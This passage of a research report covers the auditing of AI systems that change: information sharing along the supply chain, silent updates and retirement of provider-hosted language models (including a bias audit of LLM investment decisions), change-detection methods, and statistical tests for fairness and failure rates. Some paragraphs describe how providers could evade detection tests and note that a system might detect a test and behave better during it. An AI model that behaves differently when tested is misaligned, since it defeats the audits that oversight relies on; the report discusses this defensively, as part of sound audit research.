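The customer's test of the finished system should be the basic requirement, because only that system contains all the parts that affect people. The developer's tests reduce the work this takes by showing where to look. Full supply-chain audits are best kept for systems that can do serious harm, or for cases where a customer has found a fault and cannot trace it.

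### What each party must hand over

Each division of labour fails if one party lacks information that another holds. To make the tests above possible, the parties would need to exchange at least the following:

| From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Customer | Exact model version, test questions and results, effects of typical fine-tuning, known weaknesses, training compute |
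| Customer | Auditor | Access to the base and adapted models, description of the fine-tuning data and method, system prompt, added documents, filters, records of decisions |
| Customer | Base developer | Failures that also occur in the unmodified model |
| Auditor | Customer and base developer | Versions and settings tested, faults found, likely source of each fault |

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to share only some of the information that customers need when they fine-tune those models. According to the Commission's FAQ, a developer must give companies that build on its model information about its intended tasks, technical design, integration and training data. The FAQ does not list evaluation results among these items, although customers need them as a baseline. Those results belong in a separate file, which the AI Office can request.

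Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Yet anyone can download and fine-tune these models without the developer's knowledge. Customers can at least run their own tests on the original model, because they have a copy.

Companies also struggle to get even the information they are legally entitled to. The IT company that Endal and colleagues describe had trouble making sure OpenAI delivered the required documentation. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the provider of a high-risk system may not even be able to identify every supplier further up the chain. It recommends passing information through existing contracts, with some of it public, some confidential and the most sensitive part available only to regulators. A developer could then publish its overall results, share its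 test questions with customers in confidence, and show only regulators its tests for dangerous abilities. The AI Office could support this with voluntary template contract terms, which would help small customers with little bargaining power against a large developer.

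## Language models that the provider changes or withdraws after an audit

When a product uses a language model run by another firm, even a careful test of the finished product can go out of date without warning. The customer has no copy of the model, so it depends on the provider to keep serving the version that the customer tested.

### What a model identifier promises

Some model identifiers, such as "gpt-4o", are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer model. OpenAI moved the alias "chat-latest" to a new version on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Other identifiers name a snapshot, which the provider presents as a fixed version, and often include its date, as in "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a taxonomy of bad practice in software built on language models, advises programmers to call a fixed version and record which one.

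Anthropic has left the date out of its Claude snapshot names since the 4.6 generation, but promises not to change the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the configuration behind an existing identifier. Facchini reviewed six companies and found that no other provider made such a promise without restrictions. Anthropic's promise still does not cover its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings.

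Facchini uses the term "version drift" for cases where a provider keeps the model but changes how it runs. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it relaunched Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, and customers could learn of the switch from Google's changelog but not from the model's responses.

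### One audit at three dates

Facchini's study, published in November 2026, tested how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. The prompt gave each model the role of an experienced venture capitalist and described a start-up with an AI tool for learning languages. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied between prompts.

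The names signalled a gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. Each founder had attended an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one from the same three countries (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining the 36 names with the six universities gave 216 profiles. Facchini submitted each profile 25 times, so one run of one model took 5,400 calls.

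The test covered four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. A third round, on 18 and 19 October 2026, retested six models and added five pitches. The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Facchini focused on the preference for elite universities because it was large and common to all the models, which made changes easier to see. Facchini does not claim that this preference is unfair. Education is not a legally protected characteristic, and investors may have economic reasons to value an elite degree.

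By September 2026, only one of the original four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier and through the same service. Facchini had used its dated snapshot each time. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used.

### What changed in GPT-4.1

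Facchini divided each difference in average investment by the standard deviation of the amounts, a measure of how widely they vary. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, or 0.47 standard deviations. A year later the gap was €12,966, or 0.37.

| Effect on the amount, in standard deviations | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
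| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China, compared with the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK, compared with the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini tested nine effects together, including these five, and found that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons.

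The evidence for any single change is weaker. The decline in the elite effect is statistically significant if every call counts as independent. But the same 36 names recur throughout, and a model may respond unusually to particular names. None of the nine changes was significant under a stricter test that allows for this and for the number of effects tested. The study therefore supports the claim that the 2025 audit no longer described GPT-4.1, but does not establish which bias grew or shrank.

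GPT-4.1's results barely changed between September and October 2026, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation between runs. However, Claude Fable 5.1's result rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, a larger shift than GPT-4.1's over the year, and the service reported the same model name throughout. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model and cannot say whether Claude changed or its results normally vary that much.

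The cause of GPT-4.1's change is also unknown. The prompts were identical to the last character, so their wording cannot explain it. But the outputs alone cannot show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it. Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model the service reported using, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is the code that requested that model.

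### The models that replaced the originals

Facchini also compared each of the four originals with the model its provider offered a year later.

| Original and successor | Elite effect, in standard deviations | Elite gap, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 13,000 → 25,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,000 → 21,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,000 → 75,000 |
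| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,000 → 20,000 |

The overall pattern of effects differed between the original model and its successor in all four pairs. For the elite effect alone, only DeepSeek's change passed the strictest test, and the effect was positive in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day, so the other comparisons combine the effect of a new model with that of a year's delay.

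Mistral's gap in euros shrank, but its effect in standard deviations more than doubled because the successor model's investments varied much less.

DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

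The elite effect held in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the effect depended on the pitch. For each of the other five models, the largest effect was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest, whereas GPT-4.1's effect in 2025 was only about 1.3 times its effect in 2026. The choice of pitch may therefore matter more than a year's delay, although Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order and cannot fully separate the two.

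Facchini uses these results to develop a theory that a bias can persist across a whole class of models, even though the evidence for it applies to only one model and goes out of date. Facchini formed the theory after seeing the results from the first two dates, so those results illustrate the theory but do not independently test it.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini's review of public documents covered the five providers and Together AI.

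| Company | Minimum notice for generally available models | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | GPT-4.1: three months |
| Mistral | Six months | Mistral Large 2411: three months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: not yet retired |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: three and a half months |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is known |

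OpenAI's own page confirms the shorter notice for GPT-4.1, which the company announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows less than six months' notice if safety or compliance requires it, but Facchini found no stated reason. OpenAI does often keep to the policy and, according to the same page, gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, for example.

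OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of these models on the same schedule as the base models. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date.

Facchini found no public contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of its withdrawal. Providers state their notice periods only in documentation that they can edit, though large customers may have negotiated better terms. All of the periods are shorter than the year for which New York City accepts a bias audit. If an employer audited a tool built on GPT-4.1 in mid-September 2026, the audit would still have eight months left when the model shut down.

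### Earlier cases of unannounced change

Researchers noticed the problem soon after companies began to build on these models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. They also found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time when they repeated a question. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the March and June models were openly different versions. The study is therefore good evidence of how much an update can change a model, but it is not evidence of a hidden update.

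In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) note in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

Sometimes the provider is unaware of a change. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). At the worst point, they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A duty to announce changes would not have helped customers during those weeks.

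Changes in behavior have also been reported for dated snapshots. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect appeared in all eight runs of a GPT-4o snapshot in May 2026 but in none of the eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but its only evidence is the changed outputs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a Claude model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, even though the model identifier referred to a fixed snapshot.

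### Records of which version answered

Facchini proposes labelling every response with the model version that produced it. OpenAI has offered something close to this, the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a version record. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same request to six OpenAI identifiers 69,600 times, from one account and with the same settings.

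The GPT-4.1 snapshot that Facchini audited returned 163 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in 8.4 per cent of responses. Even the most stable snapshot returned 37. These figures do not show that the answers changed, because a fingerprint can change even when the model stays the same. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

These results are a problem for Facchini's advice that companies run a new audit whenever the fingerprint changes. A company that followed it would have been auditing GPT-4.1 almost continuously. With Claude Fable 5.1, the reported model name stayed the same while the results shifted, so the record would not have prompted a new audit. A useful record would list changes to the weights, standing instructions and filters separately from routine server maintenance.

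Customers would still have to trust the provider's record. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers' public documents and services. All nine offered versioned identifiers and seven published numerical safety results, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they accessed was the one described in the safety report. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it, which makes independent checks harder. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for tests in the public interest.

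The provider could offer stronger proof by running the model in a protected part of a specialized processor, which would sign each response with a code tied to the exact weights and configuration. An auditor could then check that the code matched the audited version. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the better option where a provider has a reason to conceal changes, but it needs the provider's cooperation and expensive infrastructure. The code would also change after harmless maintenance, so someone would still have to judge which changes matter.

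### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can also look for changes without the provider's help by sending the same requests repeatedly and comparing the answers. But language models often answer the same question differently even when nobody has changed them.

One method uses log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x", requested one word fragment in reply, and averaged the log probabilities over several requests. They then tested whether the averages had shifted by more than chance would explain. They tried the method on five open models that they had altered by known amounts and compared it with two existing methods.

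| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUROC here measures how well the method separates changed models from unchanged ones. The rates of false alarms and missed changes depend on the threshold the user sets, so the AUROC does not give them. The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. Among the services that responded on the marketplace OpenRouter, 23 per cent did so.

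A newer method from Chauvin and colleagues detects changes to a model from its answers alone. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even on its least random setting. A tiny change to the weights can break this tie, so that only one answer appears.

Suppose an unchanged model gives each of two answers to a prompt half the time, and the auditor has already seen both. If the auditor asks three more times, all three answers will be the same in a quarter of tests, causing a false alarm. A daily test would produce about 90 false alarms a year. With ten requests, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.2 per cent, or less than one a year. If a change has broken the tie, either test will detect it.

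Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts, with three requests for each. This gave an AUROC of 0.90 on nine altered open models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. They found suitable prompts for 78 per cent of the 131 commercial services they tried.

The log-probability method found 37 suspected changes across 189 commercial services over more than four months. The newer method found eight across 53 commercial services in 23 days, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days. One of the eight matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. Most of the others remain unconfirmed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

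The log-probability method detected no changes in 19 OpenAI services. This is weak evidence against an early change to GPT-4.1, but the monitoring ended in December 2025, nine months before Facchini's second audit.

Identifying the replacement is a separate task. Ristea and Mavroudis describe LLMmap, a tool that uses eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy. It recognises only models in its reference set, and its designers deliberately made it insensitive to small changes.

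A dishonest provider could defeat many of these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that such a provider could recognise test questions and send them to the original model, or mix answers from two models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions a technique that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's characteristic answers. Auditors can make evasion harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly.

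For an employer or a regulator, the larger limitation is that a detected change may be irrelevant. These methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which might not affect any hiring decision. They can also miss a relevant change. For example, a new filter that acts only on questions about religion would probably not change the reply to "x". The methods are most useful as an inexpensive signal to repeat the bias test.

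### Auditing a class of models, or auditing again

Facchini suggests that regulators could audit a whole class of models, such as a provider's successive releases, because a shared bias persists when any one of them is replaced. The 16 positive results support using such audits to warn of shared biases. A fund that switched from one of these models to another should expect the preference for elite universities to continue.

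A class audit is much less useful for clearing a particular model, because the elite effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. If a regulator allowed effects of up to 0.5, seven of the 16 runs would fail. A class audit also provides little evidence about biases that appear in some models but not others, such as GPT-4.1's preference for French names. Even if all the earlier models shared a bias, a provider could train its next model to remove it.

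Repeating the audit after a change gives direct evidence about the model now in use. This can be quick when the test uses invented people. One of Facchini's 5,400-call runs on Claude took 66 minutes. At that speed, a company could repeat the test whenever the provider announces a change or a detector raises an alarm, even if some alarms are false. It could also test at fixed intervals in case a change is neither announced nor detected. Under the EU AI Act, replacing the model may also require a new conformity assessment.

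If the provider gives several months' notice before retiring a model, the customer can run the old and new models on the same cases while both are available. OpenAI recommends doing this before switching. Three days' notice of a redirect leaves little time to run the comparison and even less to act on a bad result.

A repeated audit is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how much the results vary when the model stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could have the same effect. An auditor can measure this variation by running the first audit several times over a few weeks. If the elite effect ranges from 0.40 to 0.50 across those runs, a later result of 0.20 would be a reason for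 concern but 0.42 would not.

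## Statistical methods for auditing models that change

Repeating an audit after every change takes time and money, and each repetition makes it more likely that at least one audit will give a wrong result by chance. An audit that also covered a model's later versions would avoid both problems, and since 2022 researchers have been studying when such an audit is possible.

### Can one audit cover later versions?

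Most of this research measures fairness by statistical parity, which compares two groups' selection rates:

gap = | P(selected | group 1) − P(selected | group 2) |

In the earlier hiring example, Employer A's tool passed 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, a gap of 5 percentage points. A tool that selects few people can have a small gap and still have a low impact ratio. If it selects 3 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, the gap is only 2 points but the impact ratio is 0.33. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes a small gap as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, but that is not true for tools that select few people.

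#### Holding the company to its answers

Yan and Zhang consider a company that passes an audit and then swaps its model for a more profitable one. The auditor can submit cases and see the decisions, but cannot see the model. After the audit, the company may switch to any model of the same general kind that gives the same answers to the auditor's cases, since the auditor could detect different answers by resubmitting the cases. Yan and Zhang call an audit "manipulation-proof" if every model the company could switch to has a gap close to the one the auditor reported.

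An estimate from a random sample may not hold after the model changes. Suppose a lender approves all men and 100 of 200 women. An auditor who checks 100 women at random finds about 50 approvals and correctly estimates a gap in approval rates of about 50 percentage points. If the lender's model is flexible enough, the lender can then reject every woman the auditor did not check, which raises the gap to about 75 points without changing any answer the auditor has seen.

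The auditor needs far fewer questions if it knows what kind of model the lender uses. Suppose the model gives each applicant a score from 1 to 100, and the lender approves everyone at or above a single cut-off. The auditor asks about an applicant in the middle of the range, then halves the remaining range with each further question. Seven questions are enough to find the cut-off. After that, the lender cannot change any decision without contradicting one of its answers.

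Ajarra and Basu argue in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a manipulation-proof audit also prevents the lender from retraining its model, because the audit is safe only if it pins the model down completely. The number of questions the audit needs grows in line with the number needed to reconstruct the model. If the lender keeps all its answers the same, it has therefore kept essentially the same model, with high probability.

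Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, tested a method that lets a few answers change, using the COMPAS dataset of 6,172 US defendants and whether they reoffended. The relaxed method reached a set level of certainty with up to 400 fewer questions when auditing a decision tree, a reduction of about two-thirds, but it needed slightly more questions than random sampling when auditing a linear model. Yan and Zhang's original method was never substantially better than random sampling in these tests.

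The same team then proved a more general limit in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). If a model can fit any pattern of decisions, no choice of questions protects against a later switch better than random sampling, because the answer for one applicant reveals nothing about the next. Many modern models come close to this flexibility, since they can fit very large training sets almost perfectly. The team argues that regulators should get more than question-and-answer access to a model.

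#### Identifying the updates that preserve the result

Ajarra and Basu instead propose that the company declare a class of models to which it might move. The auditor takes a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, estimates the gap, and looks for models in the declared class with the same gap. These models form the "prospect class". The auditor does not need to know what kind of model the company uses now.

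For example, a lender whose model has a gap of 8 points might declare 1,000 candidate models. If the tolerance is half a point, any candidate with a gap between 7.5 and 8.5 points belongs to the prospect class, and the lender can switch to it without invalidating the audit's result.

Ajarra and Basu distinguish two levels of auditability:

- A class is weakly auditable if an auditor with enough cases can reliably find one model in it that comes as close as possible to preserving the gap.
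- It is strongly auditable if the auditor can reliably find all the models that preserve the gap and exclude all those that do not.

A company that wants to choose its own updates needs the strong version.

The main positive result is that every finite class is auditable in both senses. For weak auditing, on the order of (18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ) cases are enough, where ε is the permitted error, N is the number of candidate models and δ is the chance that the audit fails. For the lender's 1,000 models, with a permitted error of half a percentage point and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 8.6 million cases. Allowing an error of 5 points reduces it to about 86,000. The number of models matters much less, since going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only about 58 per cent more cases.

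These are worst-case figures, and the paper's experiments used far fewer cases. Ajarra and Basu started with a logistic regression and considered replacing it with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on a set of student records. Both errors exceed Ajarra and Basu's half-point tolerance, although they write that the errors stayed below it.

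Many classes are infinite, such as all linear scoring rules. Whether an auditor can handle such a class depends on its flexibility, usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can sort in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu replace it with a smaller measure, the SP dimension, which excludes differences that do not affect the gap. For instance, there are eight ways to accept or reject two women and one man, but they produce only five different gaps if direction counts. Accepting all three and rejecting all three both give a gap of zero.

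An infinite class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. A class with infinite VC dimension is neither weakly nor strongly auditable. This second result does not apply to real neural networks, which have a limited number of parameters, but the number of cases needed still grows with the SP dimension and may be impractical for a large network. For strong auditing of infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu estimate only the share of models that preserve the gap. A company cannot determine from that share whether its next model will preserve it.

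Requiring an update to preserve the gap is also different from requiring it to be fair. A candidate with a gap of 2 points falls outside the lender's prospect class, even though it treats the groups more equally than the current model. And because the gap has no sign, a model that favours women by 8 points counts as equivalent to one that favours men by 8. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), tracks which group a model favours. Rather than require updates to preserve the gap, a regulator could permit any update whose gap stays below a limit in both directions.

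#### What a regulator would have to secure

To rely on a property-preserving audit, a regulator would need the company to declare the class of its future models and stay within it. The auditor would need a random sample of cases, the system's genuine decisions on them, and the group each person belongs to. The follow-up paper relaxes the requirement for genuine decisions, but only if the chance that the company corrupts any one of them is below one half.

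The gap depends on who applies as well as on the model, so the applicant population must also stay the same, which no company can guarantee. The unchanged hiring tool had a gap of 5 points at Employer A and 9 points at Employer B.

If the auditor can run each new model on stored applications, it is simpler to calculate the new gap directly. Pymetrics did something similar when it tested every model on its bias group before release. Guarantees about future versions are most valuable when outsiders cannot test them, but a regulator would then also find it hardest to check that the company had stayed within its declared class.

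### Did an update reduce a disparity?

A company that has retrained its model for several years may claim that the updates made it fairer. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) examine how reliably an auditor can check this claim by running the updated model and the original, "frozen" model on the same people. This comparison isolates the effect of the updates.

For each reporting period, the auditor calculates the gap in sensitivity between two groups for both the frozen model and the updated model. The auditor then subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's gap and averages the results over all periods. A negative average means updating reduced the disparity. Ceross and Zhu repeat the calculation for the false-positive rate, the share of negative cases that a model wrongly flags.

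#### How an increase of 5 points becomes 3

Suppose the frozen model has a sensitivity of 50 per cent for both groups, so its true gap is zero, and the updated model has a sensitivity of 50 per cent for one group and 55 per cent for the other. Updating has therefore increased the true gap by 5 percentage points.

The auditor sees only samples, so the frozen model may seem to favour the first group by 2 points in one sample and the second group by 2 points in the next. These gaps would cancel out if the method recorded their direction, but it records only their size, so both count as 2 points. With 500 true positives from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the frozen model's average recorded gap is 1.99 points.

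The updated model's gap is large enough that a sample rarely reverses its direction, so the recorded gap averages 5.04 points, very close to the true value. The estimated increase therefore averages 5.04 − 1.99 = 3.05 points instead of 5.

Adding more periods does not correct this error. Over ten periods the average estimate is still 3.05, but the estimates vary only about a third as much, so the auditor becomes more confident in a wrong figure. Larger samples within each period help. With 25 and 100 true positives per period, the average estimate would be less than 1 point.

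#### More conclusions and more mistakes

An auditor normally reports an interval around the estimate to allow for chance. Ceross and Zhu compared several ways to construct one. In the bootstrap, a computer draws thousands of new samples from the original sample and recalculates the estimate each time. The percentile interval contains the middle 95 per cent of those recalculated estimates. The basic interval reflects the percentile interval around the original estimate. If the original estimate is 2 and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 3, the basic interval runs from 1 to 4.

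The choice of interval can change the auditor's verdict. Ceross and Zhu counted a change as an increase or a reduction only if the whole interval was more than half a point above or below zero, respectively. In the example above, the percentile interval would be inconclusive, while the basic interval would indicate an increase.

They simulated 20 histories of a regularly updated model and audited each one 100 times, with 1,250 people in each of ten periods. The table gives the results for sensitivity. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true change, should be 95 per cent.

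| Interval | Coverage | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

The percentile and basic intervals used the same data and had the same widths. Changing from percentile to basic intervals produced almost five times as many correct conclusions but 14 times as many wrong ones, and the share of conclusive audits that were wrong rose from 3.7 to 10.3 per cent. In 13 of the 43 wrong cases, the auditor would have announced a reduction in disparity that had not occurred.

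The percentile interval is not better in every case. In the example of a 5-point increase, it contained the true figure in only 12 per cent of 2,000 audits, though it correctly indicated an increase in 58 per cent of them. A more cautious method gave intervals that always contained the true figure, but its results were always inconclusive. A company that could choose the method after seeing the data could therefore often choose the verdict. To prevent this, Ceross and Zhu want the auditor to set the decision margin in advance and justify the type of interval.

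#### What else the comparison needs

A smaller gap between groups can hide a worse result for the people the audit should protect. Ceross and Zhu tested updated and frozen models on US census data on employment in 29 states. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the gap between Black and white people's false-positive rates by an average of 0.69 percentage points, but the rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher than under the frozen model. When records were weighted by the number of people each represented, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. An audit report should therefore give each group's rates under both models and explain whom the sample represents.

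The method also needs a lot of data. MetroHealth's 30 sepsis cases in Asian patients fall far short of the 500 per period in the example above. Someone must also have kept the frozen model. As with the sepsis alerts, the updated model may influence the diagnoses the auditor uses to judge both models. Ceross and Zhu's calculations do not account for this influence, and their simulations used only logistic regression.

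### Can testing continue without false alarms piling up?

Ceross and Zhu's intervals, like ordinary significance tests, are for an audit of a fixed size, not one that continues until the auditor sees something suspicious. If an auditor tests a fair model on new data every month, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps adding data and rechecking the result will eventually reject even a true hypothesis.

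An anytime-valid test limits the total chance of a false alarm, however often the auditor looks at the data. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) explain such a test as a game in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*.

#### A test as a series of bets

A sceptic who suspects that a hiring tool favours men starts with $1. In each round she bets half her money that the tool will treat a randomly chosen man better than a randomly chosen woman, and then sees its decisions on both.

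| Decisions | Effect on her money |
|---|---|
| Man selected, woman rejected | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| Woman selected, man rejected | Multiplied by 0.5 |
| Same decision for both | Unchanged |

If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, the first two outcomes are equally likely and she gains nothing on average. Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check her money after every round and declare the tool unfair if it reaches $20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

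Now suppose the tool selects 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. The sceptic wins 42 per cent of rounds and loses 12 per cent. Her money typically grows by about 9 per cent a round and reaches $20 after roughly 35 rounds.

Chugg and colleagues adjust the bet after each round, using only earlier results, and allow bets in either direction. Their basic test checks for any difference, so with enough data it will detect a trivial one. They also provide a version that allows differences within a set tolerance, which would suit a regulator better.

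A long fair period can make the test slow to detect a later problem. If the tool at first selects half of each group, the sceptic would typically have less than a tenth of a cent left after 100 rounds of the fixed bet. If retraining then produced the 60 and 30 per cent rates, she would need about 117 rounds, instead of 35, to reach $20. Adjusting the bets reduces this loss, because she risks less when she sees no difference. Zhou and colleagues also divide the starting money among bets that begin at different times, so some of it is still available when the model changes.

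#### Letting the auditor choose the cases

Zhou and colleagues extend the method to audits in which earlier results determine which cases the auditor tests next. Their audit looks for any subgroup of at least 5 per cent of cases on which a system performs below a set standard. They tried it on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate its tests on the weak categories. In some experiments, the tests reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

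Such an audit gives a clear result when it finds a failing subgroup, but a pass may mean only that the auditor searched badly. In the simulations, flawed systems frequently passed when the auditor followed a weak plan fixed in advance. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup that exists.

These tests could support the continuous evaluation that Galdón-Clavell recommends, in which the deployer remains responsible for checking its system and independent firms can supply the analysis. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, could have added each new shortlist to a running test instead of waiting five years for an audit.

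### Stating conformity as a failure rate

Before a regulator can use any of these tests to certify a system, it has to decide what probability of failure is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major AI framework specifies one. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability and define the inputs to which it applies, as aviation standards do for aircraft functions.

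deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, turns this idea into a certificate with an end date. A hospital might certify that its system for drafting discharge letters makes a serious error in fewer than 1 per cent of letters, with 95 per cent confidence, until 30 June. The certificate would apply to one fixed configuration, including the model version, prompts and tools, and to a stated mix of patients. If the configuration changed, monitoring raised an alarm or the date passed, the hospital would have to return to a fallback, such as having doctors write the letters.

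deVadoss contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose conformity assessment has no stated confidence level or expiry. The criticism about expiry is fair for systems that providers assess themselves, but certificates from notified bodies do expire.

#### Why one deployment needs 299 trials

Suppose a system fails in exactly 1 per cent of cases. Its chance of completing one trial without failure is 0.99, and its chance of completing *n* independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs enough trials that a system this bad would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

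0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs 299 trials without a failure. At that confidence level, *n* trials without a failure rule out a rate above approximately 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact calculation to tests for harmful outputs from AI models. No failures in 520 prompts rules out a rate above 0.57 per cent, and none in 2,100 rules out a rate above 0.14 per cent.

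Looser limits on the failure rate need much less testing. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives about 45 trials for a 5 per cent limit at 90 per cent confidence, while *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives about three billion trials for a limit of one failure in a billion at 95 per cent confidence.

A single failure makes the 299-trial test inconclusive. An auditor who wants to allow one failure must plan for 473 trials from the start, because extending the test after a failure would raise the chance of passing a bad system. An anytime-valid test can be extended without raising that chance above the chosen limit. The auditor could start with $1 and bet that the true failure rate is 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, multiplying the money by about 1.008 after each success and by 0.2 after each failure. The money would reach $20 after 373 successes with no failures, and each failure would increase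 the number of successes needed by about 200.

The cases must also be a random sample of real use. In deVadoss's simulations, a deployer that chose a favourable mix of cases raised the chance of certification for an unacceptable system from 0.2 per cent to 46 per cent. A system might also detect a test and behave better during it. To prevent this, the auditor could secretly choose which real cases to check, file an encrypted record of the choice in advance, and reveal the choice afterwards.

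#### Certifying every new version

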